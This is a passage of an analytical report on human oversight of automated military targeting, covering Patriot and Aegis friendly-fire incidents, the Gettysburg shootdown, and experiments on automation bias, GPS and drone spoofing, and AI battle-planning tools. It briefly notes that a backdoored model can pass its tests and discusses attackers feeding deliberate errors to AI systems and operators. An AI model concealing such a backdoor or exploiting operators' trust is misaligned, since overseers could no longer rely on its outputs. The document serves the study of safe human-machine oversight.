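Hawley gives no exact decision time for this case, but says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask the Air Force for permission. The tactical director could have prevented the launch by checking the batteries' mode before giving the order. Operators can also abort a Patriot interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley calls this hindsight and argues that the crews did what their training and commanders had taught them. Hawley's objection is convincing about the abort, because people who still believed the target was a ballistic missile had no reason to abort the interceptor.

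The standby rule meant that a person again had to approve firing, but the order that counted as approval sounded like an order to prepare. This kind of safeguard works only if the person giving the order knows that it is the decision to fire.

Sources disagree about how much Patriot did by itself in 2003. Hawley attributes the shootdowns to the use of automatic mode. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Hawley specifies that Patriot was in automatic mode when it shot down the F/A-18, so the person probably confirmed the target in the Tornado case. If so, Patriot killed three friendly airmen in two different modes, one of which required human approval.

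### Nine attacks and 41,000 friendly flights

Hawley counts two mistaken attacks among 11 Patriot engagements in the war. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents and 12 engagements, but in the third incident, on 25 March, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to the jet. Hawley's count is therefore the better measure of how often Patriot fired at the wrong target.

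The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties, or individual flights, and only nine ballistic missile attacks, which is more than 4,500 friendly flights for every attack. With so few real targets, even a very low error rate makes a large share of alarms false, so two errors in 11 does not necessarily mean the system was very inaccurate. If the system mistakes a fraction *p* of friendly sorties for missiles and detects all nine attacks, the chance that an alarm is real is 9/(9 + 41,000*p*).

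| Friendly sorties mistaken for missiles | Expected false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |

The third row reproduces the two shootdowns and nine real attacks. It overstates Patriot's accuracy, because many of the 41,000 flights never came near a battery and crews may have rejected other false alarms. Even so, a system can identify almost every friendly aircraft correctly and still be wrong in one alarm out of five. Crews who have practised mainly against simulated attacks will also tend to overestimate the chance that an alarm is real.

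### The Vincennes and an airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 appeared on its radar. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar tracks, helps classify them and can direct the ship's missiles. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

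The Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis also identified the aircraft as civilian. Ding, who draws on the Navy's investigation, says only that its altitude data were accurate. If the crew saw a "civilian" label and fired anyway, they rejected the system's identification, but if they misread the altitude, they may have thought they were following the system.

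The crew had reason to expect an attack, because intelligence had warned of one that weekend and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the *Stark*, a year earlier. But Ding also describes two ways accurate data could have produced the report of a descent. The Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Someone may also have read out the aircraft's range, which shrinks as it approaches, as if it were the altitude.

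The other explanation is that the crew confused two aircraft because a track number was reassigned. Aegis had given the airliner the track number 4474, then may have automatically replaced it with 4131, a number entered by a nearby American ship. The old number passed to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A crew member who asked about 4474 would then have received accurate information about the Navy aircraft, which was descending. This explanation is unproven, but it would account for several people making the same mistake.

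About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on the radar and the decision to fire. That was four times as long as the crew that shot down the Tornado had, although the *Vincennes* was also fighting the speedboats. Captain Will Rogers III, who commanded the ship, could have held fire, and any operator who compared two altitude readings for the right track could have challenged the report.

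The Navy and Congress mainly blamed human error under stress. They pointed to "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the evidence to it. Later researchers put more weight on information overload and the awkward displays. The Navy's 153-page report refers to Rogers more than 70 times, but Ding found no mention of RCA, the company that developed Aegis. The system had the correct information but did not present it in a form that made the aircraft's climb easy to see, so the usual summary, that the computer was right and the crew overrode it, is too hard on the crew.

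### The Gettysburg and the missing friendly reply

In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets had just attacked the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. That night the *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times.

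The jets appeared on the ship's system as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew identified them as anti-ship cruise missiles. Several safeguards had failed or were working badly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists intermittent faults in the IFF equipment, including out-of-date returns and a failure to match them with shared tracks. Link 16, the data network over which aircraft and ships exchange their positions, had failed repeatedly and was down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar plane overhead had problems with its radar.

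The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that IFF and Link 16 were working. The mistake about IFF was especially dangerous because an operator who does not know about a fault will treat a missing reply as nearly conclusive evidence of an enemy missile when it is very weak evidence. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an enemy missile never replies and that working equipment picks up 99 per cent of friendly replies. A missile is then 100 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to show no reply. If a fault means that the equipment picks up only half of friendly replies, a missile is only twice as likely to show no reply.

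A crew that believed a cruise missile was approaching would have felt unable to wait, because a missile 30 kilometres away travelling at 250 metres a second arrives in two minutes. The *Gettysburg* fired its two missiles within about a minute of each other.

The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, could have refused to fire, and the crew monitoring the air picture in the ship's combat information centre could have challenged the identification. Elsewhere in the carrier's group, a military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had labelled an enemy missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. TWZ adds that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

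The Navy's investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither responsible nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little training together, too little challenge from the crew and poor cohesion across the group. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

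The summary does not mention IFF or Link 16. But naval officers told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the shootdown. The spending suggests the Navy took the software faults more seriously than its summary indicates. Hodges's decision and the faults were both necessary for the accident, since a working IFF system would have identified the jets, and a crew that knew the system was broken would have had reason to check by other means.

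### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the same day that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake (CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026)). Unnamed sources soon blamed a Kuwaiti fighter, rather than the ground-launched missiles that CENTCOM's phrase suggests. TWZ traces that claim to a Wall Street Journal report citing three people familiar with the first accounts of the incident.

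It is not known what the Kuwaiti pilot's instruments showed or whether the F-15Es' IFF equipment was on. The pilot presumably mistook the jets for Iranian aircraft. Iran was attacking Kuwait with missiles and drones, and a drone had killed six American soldiers there the day before. Nobody has said how long the pilot had to decide.

If the reports are right, the Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot was the last person who could have prevented the attack. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US Air Force fighter pilot said that pilots normally query another aircraft by IFF and, if no friendly code comes back, fly close enough to look at it. Even jets with their IFF switched off, the former pilot said, would not be legitimate targets unless they showed hostile intent. Because all six crew members had ejected safely, the former pilot thought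 the missile was probably a heat-seeker with a fairly small warhead, fired from behind.

Investigators had published no final findings by early December 2026. An October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still relied on CENTCOM's statement from March and gave no cause. For now, the incident is best treated as a probable human error with no known AI cause. It is a useful comparison for the other cases because it suggests that a pilot can make the same kind of mistake without an automated system like Patriot choosing the target.

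On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the Pentagon will now use the term "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". The new term may be misleading, since a crew can aim accurately at an aircraft it has misidentified. CENTCOM's assessment is preliminary, and Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, notes that it was still unclear whether anything had directly hit the jet.

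### Hawley's case for better training

Crews need to know when a particular output is reliable, and Hawley argues that the Army did not teach this. The Patriot crews might not have shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 if they had trusted their machines less, but less trust would not have saved the airliner, because Aegis recorded its altitude correctly.

After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced Patriot crews' experience and training. It expected them to trust the system, and an Army board later criticised their training as "rote drills". Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A member of the Army's investigating team read it after the 2003 shootdowns and said it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the 2003 war. This makes Hawley's explanation more credible than one worked out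 afterwards, although Hawley is the only source for the team member's remark.

Hawley does not think training alone is enough. Air defence crews may watch a screen for days without incident before they have to intervene, a job that one general described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers people very bad at this kind of monitoring and calls it unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, increased oversight of decisions to fire and begun to teach crews how to question Patriot's classifications. But the Army had not made the training much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

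Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have prevented much, because they would have had the same faulty IFF and just as little time. This objection is strong in the Tornado case but weaker in the F/A-18 case, where a tactical director who remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode could have avoided the launch even with a false track on the screen.

### The Army and the Navy compared

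Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference between Patriot and Aegis mainly to the two services' policies. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each contact, and its training emphasised their responsibility and the equipment's faults. Both approaches still ended in disaster, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident.

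Patriot and Aegis do similar work, but comparing them does not isolate the effect of policy. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as almost all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence it. Aegis crews can switch on automatic IFF queries, automatic identification and automatic firing separately. The Navy therefore had more ways to combine people and automation, whatever its policies. The wars also differed, and Kahn and colleagues do not compare how many times each system fired correctly.

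Putting people in charge also achieves little if they apply a rule as rigidly as a computer would. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual to show that the service was cautious about its equipment. The manual warns that IFF may not be working properly and advises crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that doesn't reply, but if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". On a ship with a faulty IFF receiver, that rule could lead a careful crew to shoot down a friendly jet. The *Gettysburg*'s crew made much the same inference 33 years later, whether or not they had seen the manual.

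The *Gettysburg* shootdown came a month after Kahn and colleagues published their report. It supports their view that relying on human judgement does not remove the danger, but also weakens the idea that the Navy's culture made its crews sceptical of their equipment. Watchstanders had seen the IFF system fail repeatedly during the deployment, yet the people on duty that night assumed it was working.

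### Ding's case against late testing

Ding examines an earlier period, when contractors designed the software. The Pentagon typically used a "waterfall" process, in which officials write detailed requirements, a contractor builds the system to match them, and operators try it only near the end, when fundamental changes are expensive.

Ding's best evidence comes from Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, argued in the 1970s for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but the company did not include it. Jaffe told Ding that after RCA sent the Navy its software requirements, the two sides held a single review meeting that lasted a few hours. Later trials were also unrealistic, because crews could often work out roughly when a simulated attack would come, from which direction and with what type of weapon. Congressional auditors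 had gathered their evidence on this before the *Vincennes* fired, so the shootdown cannot have prompted them to look for flaws.

An earlier Patriot failure had a similar background but the opposite result. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer had run for so long without a restart that a timing error had built up. Specialists knew about the error and had already written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. The software's designers did not know enough about how soldiers were using it.

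The theory has limits, because if the Pentagon developed most of its software this way, the method alone cannot explain why some systems had fatal accidents and others did not. Ding's example of a better process is a flight-planning program that an Air Force team repaired within 12 hours during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, with constant advice from its users. Ding acknowledges that this example comes from a single mission. Unlike air defence software, the program also did not have to identify an enemy.

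The *Gettysburg* case is a good test of Ding's theory, which was published two months earlier. Sailors had seen the IFF and Link 16 faults for weeks, as Ding would expect. However, TWZ reports that crew members did not properly pass information about the failures up the chain of command. The information got stuck inside the Navy before it could reach a software developer, so a better contract with the manufacturer would have solved only part of the problem.

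Ding best explains why the crews had misleading information, and Hawley best explains why they did not question it. The two explanations overlap more than they seem to, since Hawley also criticises how the Pentagon develops software, and Ding relies on Hawley for much of the Patriot evidence. In the Patriot and *Gettysburg* cases, the easiest remedy would have drawn on both explanations. It would have been to tell the crew, before each watch, which parts of the system had known faults and which were not working at all.

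### From written rules to trained models

Much of this would also apply if a trained model had classified the aircraft. A better classifier would not have stopped the order that launched the missile at the F/A-18, or helped an operator who asked about the wrong track number. A developer could advertise a model as 99.9 per cent accurate on friendly aircraft, but under the conditions of 2003 most of its alarms would still be false because friendly flights far outnumbered real attacks, as the first row of the table shows.

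A trained model might do better than Patriot's rules in unclear cases. Hawley calls those rules "brittle", meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. A model could combine many weak clues, such as small changes in speed and the shape of the radar echo, that engineers would not know how to turn into rules. But the most important situations are too rare to provide many training examples. The 2003 war had two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, so engineers would have to simulate most of the difficult cases.

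It would also be harder to fix one fault without affecting anything else, because retraining a model to stop it mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles could change its output in other situations. Ding's advice to involve operators early and update software often would still help to find such faults. But every update would need new tests against the full range of aircraft, and crews would have to learn the new version's weaknesses, since what a Patriot operator had learned over several years could go out of date in a month.

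These accidents suggest that an enemy can make crews more likely to shoot down the wrong aircraft without interfering with the software. The *Vincennes* was already in a gun battle, the *Gettysburg* was expecting more Houthi missiles, and Kuwait had been under Iranian attack for days. Cheap drones that force a crew to stay alert all night may contribute to such a mistake even if none of them gets through. The accidents don't show how often an attack on the software would succeed.

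On the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, one of the clearest warnings was a spoken radio call telling the ship to stop shooting. An uncrewed wingman could send an automatic alarm instead, but the data link would have to work and the ship's crew would have to believe the alarm. No one would die in the aircraft, but without a pilot aboard, the next crew to make this mistake may take longer to find out what it has been shooting at.

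## Experiments on people who supervise or take advice from machines

In an experiment, researchers can show hundreds of people the same aircraft, give them the same wrong advice and count how many accept it, whereas nobody can repeat the *Gettysburg* shootdown with a better-prepared crew to see whether it would hold fire. Experiments lose some realism because the participants are usually civilians or students and face no consequences for a wrong answer.

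### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an unusually large experiment of this kind for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruiting 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

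Each respondent looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's armed forces or an enemy's. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Respondents practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned immediately whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, the researchers obscured part of the aircraft and gave respondents only seven or ten seconds.

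In most test rounds, the respondent gave an answer and then received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still being tested and trained. The respondent could then keep or change the first answer. The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so about half were wrong regardless of how the instructions described the adviser. For comparison, about one round in nine included no advice.

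Horowitz and Kahn measured reliance by how often people switched their answer after seeing advice. People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds that included advice. Those who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after advice from the AI, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. Switching was about three percentage points more common in the harder rounds.

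Switching to an adviser's answer is not necessarily a sign of automation bias. Respondents identified only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have scored 50. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow an adviser described as well tested, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. Respondents also switched after advice from a human analyst, and they did so more often than after advice from the AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested. They switched more often for the AI only when the adviser was described as still in training.

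### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to judge when to check it. They compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding. They measured respondents' background in AI with a short quiz and questions about their familiarity with AI and experience of using it. With other factors held constant, the estimated switching rate after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and 16 per cent at the top.

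The fall at the top is based on few people, since only 25 of roughly 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly. A person's background was also a weak predictor of whether they would switch in a given round.

The larger problem is that the switching rate counts good and bad decisions alike. Someone who corrects two mistakes in ten rounds has the same rate, 20 per cent, as someone who abandons two correct answers. A result in the paper's appendix is more useful because it reflects whether switches were improvements. Among people who had done badly in practice, the accuracy of their switching rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. Knowledge of AI may help weak performers choose which advice to accept, although people who know about AI could differ in other ways.

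### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The director of a compulsory course invited 529 cadets to take part in return for a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

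To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which the picture still showed enough to check the AI's answer.

| Measure | Cadets | Comparable members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for that rate | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, although their rate is based on only 20 such mistakes. This does not mean they caught 92 per cent of the AI's errors, because some had already made the same error and the advice confirmed it. If people were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, wrong advice overturned roughly 11 per cent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 per cent of the public's. The cadets' advantage may therefore be larger than in the headline figures.

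Military education may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task and took it three years later, after chatbots had become common. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, attitudes to AI, background in AI, age and sex. The practice scores were based on only five aircraft, however, which is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have missed part of skill's effect. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the training was responsible, and recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other services and mid-career officers.

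The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds and the public in 45 per cent, and treats this as algorithm aversion. These figures probably exaggerate people's reluctance. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the respondent switched to it. The cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, close to the 524 expected if it includes every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then received matching advice was counted as rejecting it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

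They regard the cadets as better calibrated partly because of how they responded to the adviser's description. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. But the advice was equally unreliable in both cases, so the cadets were relying on a label unrelated to accuracy. Serving officers would often have to rely on such labels too, even though a model with a backdoor can pass its tests.

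The task was easier than work in a command post in two ways. Respondents gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas a Patriot crew saw the machine's classification first. Respondents also had a picture of the aircraft to check. In some rounds the researchers hid one feature completely, which put respondents closer to the position of a pilot who sees only a symbol. The analysis of automation bias excluded those rounds because nobody could have verified the advice.

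The experiment did not measure errors of omission either, in which a person fails to act because the machine raises no alarm. An enemy who hides a launcher from a recognition model is trying to cause that kind of error. The survey's seven-second limit also put participants under much less pressure than an approaching missile would.

### Drones that report a false position

Supervising drones is harder in one respect, because the operator must divide attention among several machines. In a simulation with 36 people, mostly in their twenties, each participant supervised three drones in one 18-minute session and six in another. They sent the drones to targets, steered them around hazards and counted road junctions in the drones' video. Meanwhile, simulated spoofing attacks turned some drones at least 30 degrees off course.

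Participants received a warning 10 to 20 seconds after each attack, showing which drone might be affected. Nearly half of the warnings were false alarms. Participants checked each warning by comparing the view from the drone's camera with its reported position on the map, and they could then take control of the drone and send it home. They recognised 78 per cent of the real attacks and 84 per cent of the false alarms. Overall, they were right about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent if they had believed every warning. Twelve participants lost at least one drone.

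This is the most direct experimental support for giving operators an independent source of information. The spoofing had not affected the camera, and most participants used it well without formal training in detecting attacks. But they knew attacks were possible, and they learned from the warnings where and when to look. The experiment did not test whether they would have noticed an attack without a warning.

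The results would also look worse if real attacks were rare. If only one warning in 20 were genuine, an operator with the same accuracy would recall about four unaffected drones for every spoofed one. That may be acceptable for a cheap reconnaissance drone but could ruin a mission that depends on a few uncrewed wingmen.

The average damage from hazards was 9.6 points when participants supervised three drones and 31.4 when they supervised six, but the number of drones had no significant effect on how well they detected attacks. This may be because the warnings gave them only one drone to investigate at a time, even with six. Without warnings, six drones would probably be much harder to watch than three. Participants who took longer to decide were right less often, but difficult cases probably took longer, so this is no reason to hurry operators.

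Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, used an experiment of this kind to study how operators decide whether a drone has been hacked. They inferred two main strategies from the operators' actions and found no significant difference in how often each led to a correct decision. Designers can perhaps leave operators some freedom in how they check a drone, as long as they have good means of checking it.

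### Student pilots with false instruments

A pilot may get no warning that an aircraft's GPS is being spoofed. Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested 30 student pilots in a simulator of a small Cessna. False navigation data led towards the wrong airport on one flight and, in poor visibility, towards a parallel runway on another. On a third, the speed reading fell to zero soon after take-off. The researchers left out alarms, backup systems and air traffic control, so the pilots had to notice the problem themselves.

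The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. A wingman flying at 250 metres a second would cover nearly 12 kilometres in that time. All the pilots seem to have suspected a failed instrument first, and those who responded quickly did not always diagnose the problem correctly. Some lost control of the situation, for example by diving steeply to regain speed they had not lost.

Beginners took 52 seconds on average to respond and the most advanced students 42, but the paper's statistical test does not support the claim that experience made the difference. Such a test is meant to compare the variation between groups with the variation within them. The reported result, *F* = 221.90, is exactly what one gets by comparing the level numbers 1, 2 and 3 with the three average times, which has no bearing on whether experienced pilots respond faster. A separate test linked experience with how well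 the pilots coped, and the more experienced ones were readier to radio for help.

The pilots also had some reason for their first guess. An aircraft normally measures its airspeed from air pressure, so a faulty instrument could make the reading fall to zero, but a false satellite signal would not. This part of the experiment is therefore a better test of how pilots respond to false instrument readings in general than of whether they recognise spoofing.

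On the flight to the wrong airport, the simulator could not falsify the moving map, so a pilot who compared it with the main flight display could have seen the aircraft leaving its route. But across the three flights, the pilots spent about 71 per cent of their viewing time on the main display and the accompanying navigation figures. An independent source of information helps only if people look at it, and in the drone simulation a warning prompted them to do so.

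Durieux and colleagues cite two earlier studies that measured trust in a cockpit system subjected to a simulated attack and found that it fell after the attack. One of the studies used only professional pilots. Distrust is sensible while the attack lasts, but if it persists after engineers have repaired the system, a single attack will have left the crew worse off.

### AI planners in a simulated command post

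The US Air Force has been testing AI with serving air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a command post. In a series of two-week experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), companies write planning software and the battle managers use it in simulated combat. Their task was to match weapons to targets in the second sprint, in July 2025, and to draw up broader plans of attack and defence in the third, that September.

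The figures for the second sprint come from Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Those for the third come from *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account.

| Sprint | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Second | About 16 minutes for 3 plans | About 8 seconds for 10 plans, not all usable |
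| Third | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, with 97% of plans viable for the best tool |

The gain in speed is so large that the exact figures hardly matter. The quality of the plans is less certain. Claude said that the software in the second sprint might propose a weapon with an infrared seeker for a target under cloud. According to the U.S. Department of War, the software was about as accurate as people, and a single adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent.

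The third sprint cannot show whether the developers have overcome the problem with weather, because its simulation did not fully include weather. People added effects such as closed airfields by hand. The results also compare the best tool, at 97 per cent, with typical human performance, at 48 per cent. Henley does not explain who judged the plans or by what standard.

Official accounts also differ on the number of plans. By Claude's figures, the software produced about three times as many plans as people did, but *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025) gives 30 times as many. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

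Someone still has to check the plans. If 70 per cent are valid, a set of ten contains three bad ones on average. The software saves nearly 16 minutes, but checking all ten plans at a little over a minute and a half each would use up that time. A commander in a hurry could stop at the first plan that passed, but nobody could check all the plans in a set of 300. The most important number for human oversight is therefore how often battle managers noticed an unusable plan, and the published accounts do not give it.

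Later experiments have not filled this gap. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes a May 2026 exercise in which the Air Force combined several tools. A battle manager said that the team could complete five or six assignments in the time it had needed for one a week earlier, though some of the improvement may have come from practice. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes a researcher who concluded that well-designed software can free an operator's "cognitive resources", but it gives no figures. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on the operators, so the error rates may exist.

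### Stated trust and actual reliance

First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third sprint, told the Air Force that she was sceptical at first but grew more trusting after seeing plans that were "about 80% solutions", which she used as a starting point for her own. This is a good way to use the software if the operator knows which parts of a plan need work. Accounts of military AI often include remarks like hers, but people's reported trust is a poor guide to their behaviour.

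The West Point experiment provides some of the best evidence that people's stated trust in AI is a poor guide to how they use its advice. Cadets scored 0.61 on a general scale of trust in AI and comparable members of the public scored 0.59, yet the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often. Neither people's beliefs about AI nor their background in it predicted who would follow a wrong recommendation.

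The cadets' individual answers were also more mixed than a single score suggests. They were more likely than the public both to see benefits in AI and to worry about its dangers. Among the public, people who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by seven points.

The mismatch probably has several causes. Survey respondents answer questions about AI in general, while an operator has to judge one recommendation about one aircraft in a few seconds. Respondents may also give the answer they think a responsible officer should give. In the flight simulator, beginners expressed less confidence in satellite navigation than advanced students did, but an observer judged the beginners more likely to rely on it despite visible contradictions. That comparison is tentative because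 the observer worked alone and used unvalidated measures.

Surveys of military personnel have the same weakness. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, who found that some military groups trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". An officer who holds that view can still approve a target after only a glance when many others are waiting for review.

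The public evidence on pilots' trust in cockpit AI is largely anecdotal. The War Zone reports that in DARPA tests several years ago, at least one pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in danger. By contrast, the pilots whom Col. Helfrich watched learning to direct wingmen in simulation wanted less information as they gained experience. Neither account shows whether the pilots were right. To find out, researchers would have to record each time a pilot overruled the software or accepted its decision, and work out which choice would have been better.

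Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, argues that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents. That comfort is useful only if the agents are reliable enough to justify it. An air force that measures success by rising trust could train its crews into automation bias.

### Training and display design

Reliable equipment can make this problem worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently highly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A crew that practises for months with a nearly perfect classifier has little reason to check it and little experience of how it fails.

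Instructors can respond by inserting wrong recommendations into exercises. This would give crews the experience of machine failure that Hawley found missing from Patriot training. It would work best for faults that instructors know about, such as a classifier that confuses aircraft with anti-radiation missiles. The errors would have to be rare enough to be realistic, because a crew that expects one in every exercise may start rejecting good advice. The West Point results are encouraging but do not test such a programme, since the researchers did not randomly assign people to training.

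Displays could also help by showing how certain the machine is. The cadets' response to the descriptions of the adviser suggests that some operators would use this information. But it would have to be accurate, and it would mislead them if an attack made the model give wrong answers with high confidence.

Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that a machine's explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or take too much effort to follow. Designs that made people verify the output worked better. For example, an air defence display might show the raw altitude readings and have the operator identify a track before revealing the computer's label. This takes time, so it suits a slow-moving contact at long range better than a missile a minute away.

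### When an enemy chooses the errors

The West Point experiment suggests that people with military training catch a machine's errors more often when they can check the evidence themselves, but it does not establish whether the training is the reason. Unlike the West Point experiment, the navigation experiments exposed people, including pilots with professional licences, to deliberate deception. But those people were checking a position or a cockpit instrument, which is simpler than deciding whether an AI has mistaken a bus for a rocket launcher.

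In the experiments by Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin, the AI was wrong about half the time and at random. An attacker would be more likely to leave the system accurate for weeks and then cause one plausible error at the worst moment. By Lyell and Coiera's finding, the weeks of accuracy would encourage the crew to rely on the system. The attacker might also alter what the crew sees so that it agrees with the system's false label. The published accounts of the Air Force's sprints do not mention any attempt to feed false data to the software or the battle managers.

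An air force could test this by giving one group of operators accidental errors and another the same number of errors chosen by a red team, then comparing how many each group caught. The main practical obstacle is that realistic errors are rare. To detect a difference as large as the one between 18 and 8 per cent, researchers would need roughly 175 wrong recommendations in each group. If the machine were wrong once in 100 times, each group would have to judge 17,500 recommendations. At ten seconds each, that would take about 49 hours, or half an hour per person if each group had 100 operators.

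## Rules for human control and what testing can show about them

An experiment like that would show how many of a machine's errors a crew catches, but none of the main rules on autonomous weapons sets a minimum for this. The rules describe decisions that people must be able to make and call for realistic tests of the weapon. Each government decides how well informed those decisions have to be and how much testing is enough.

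### American and British policy

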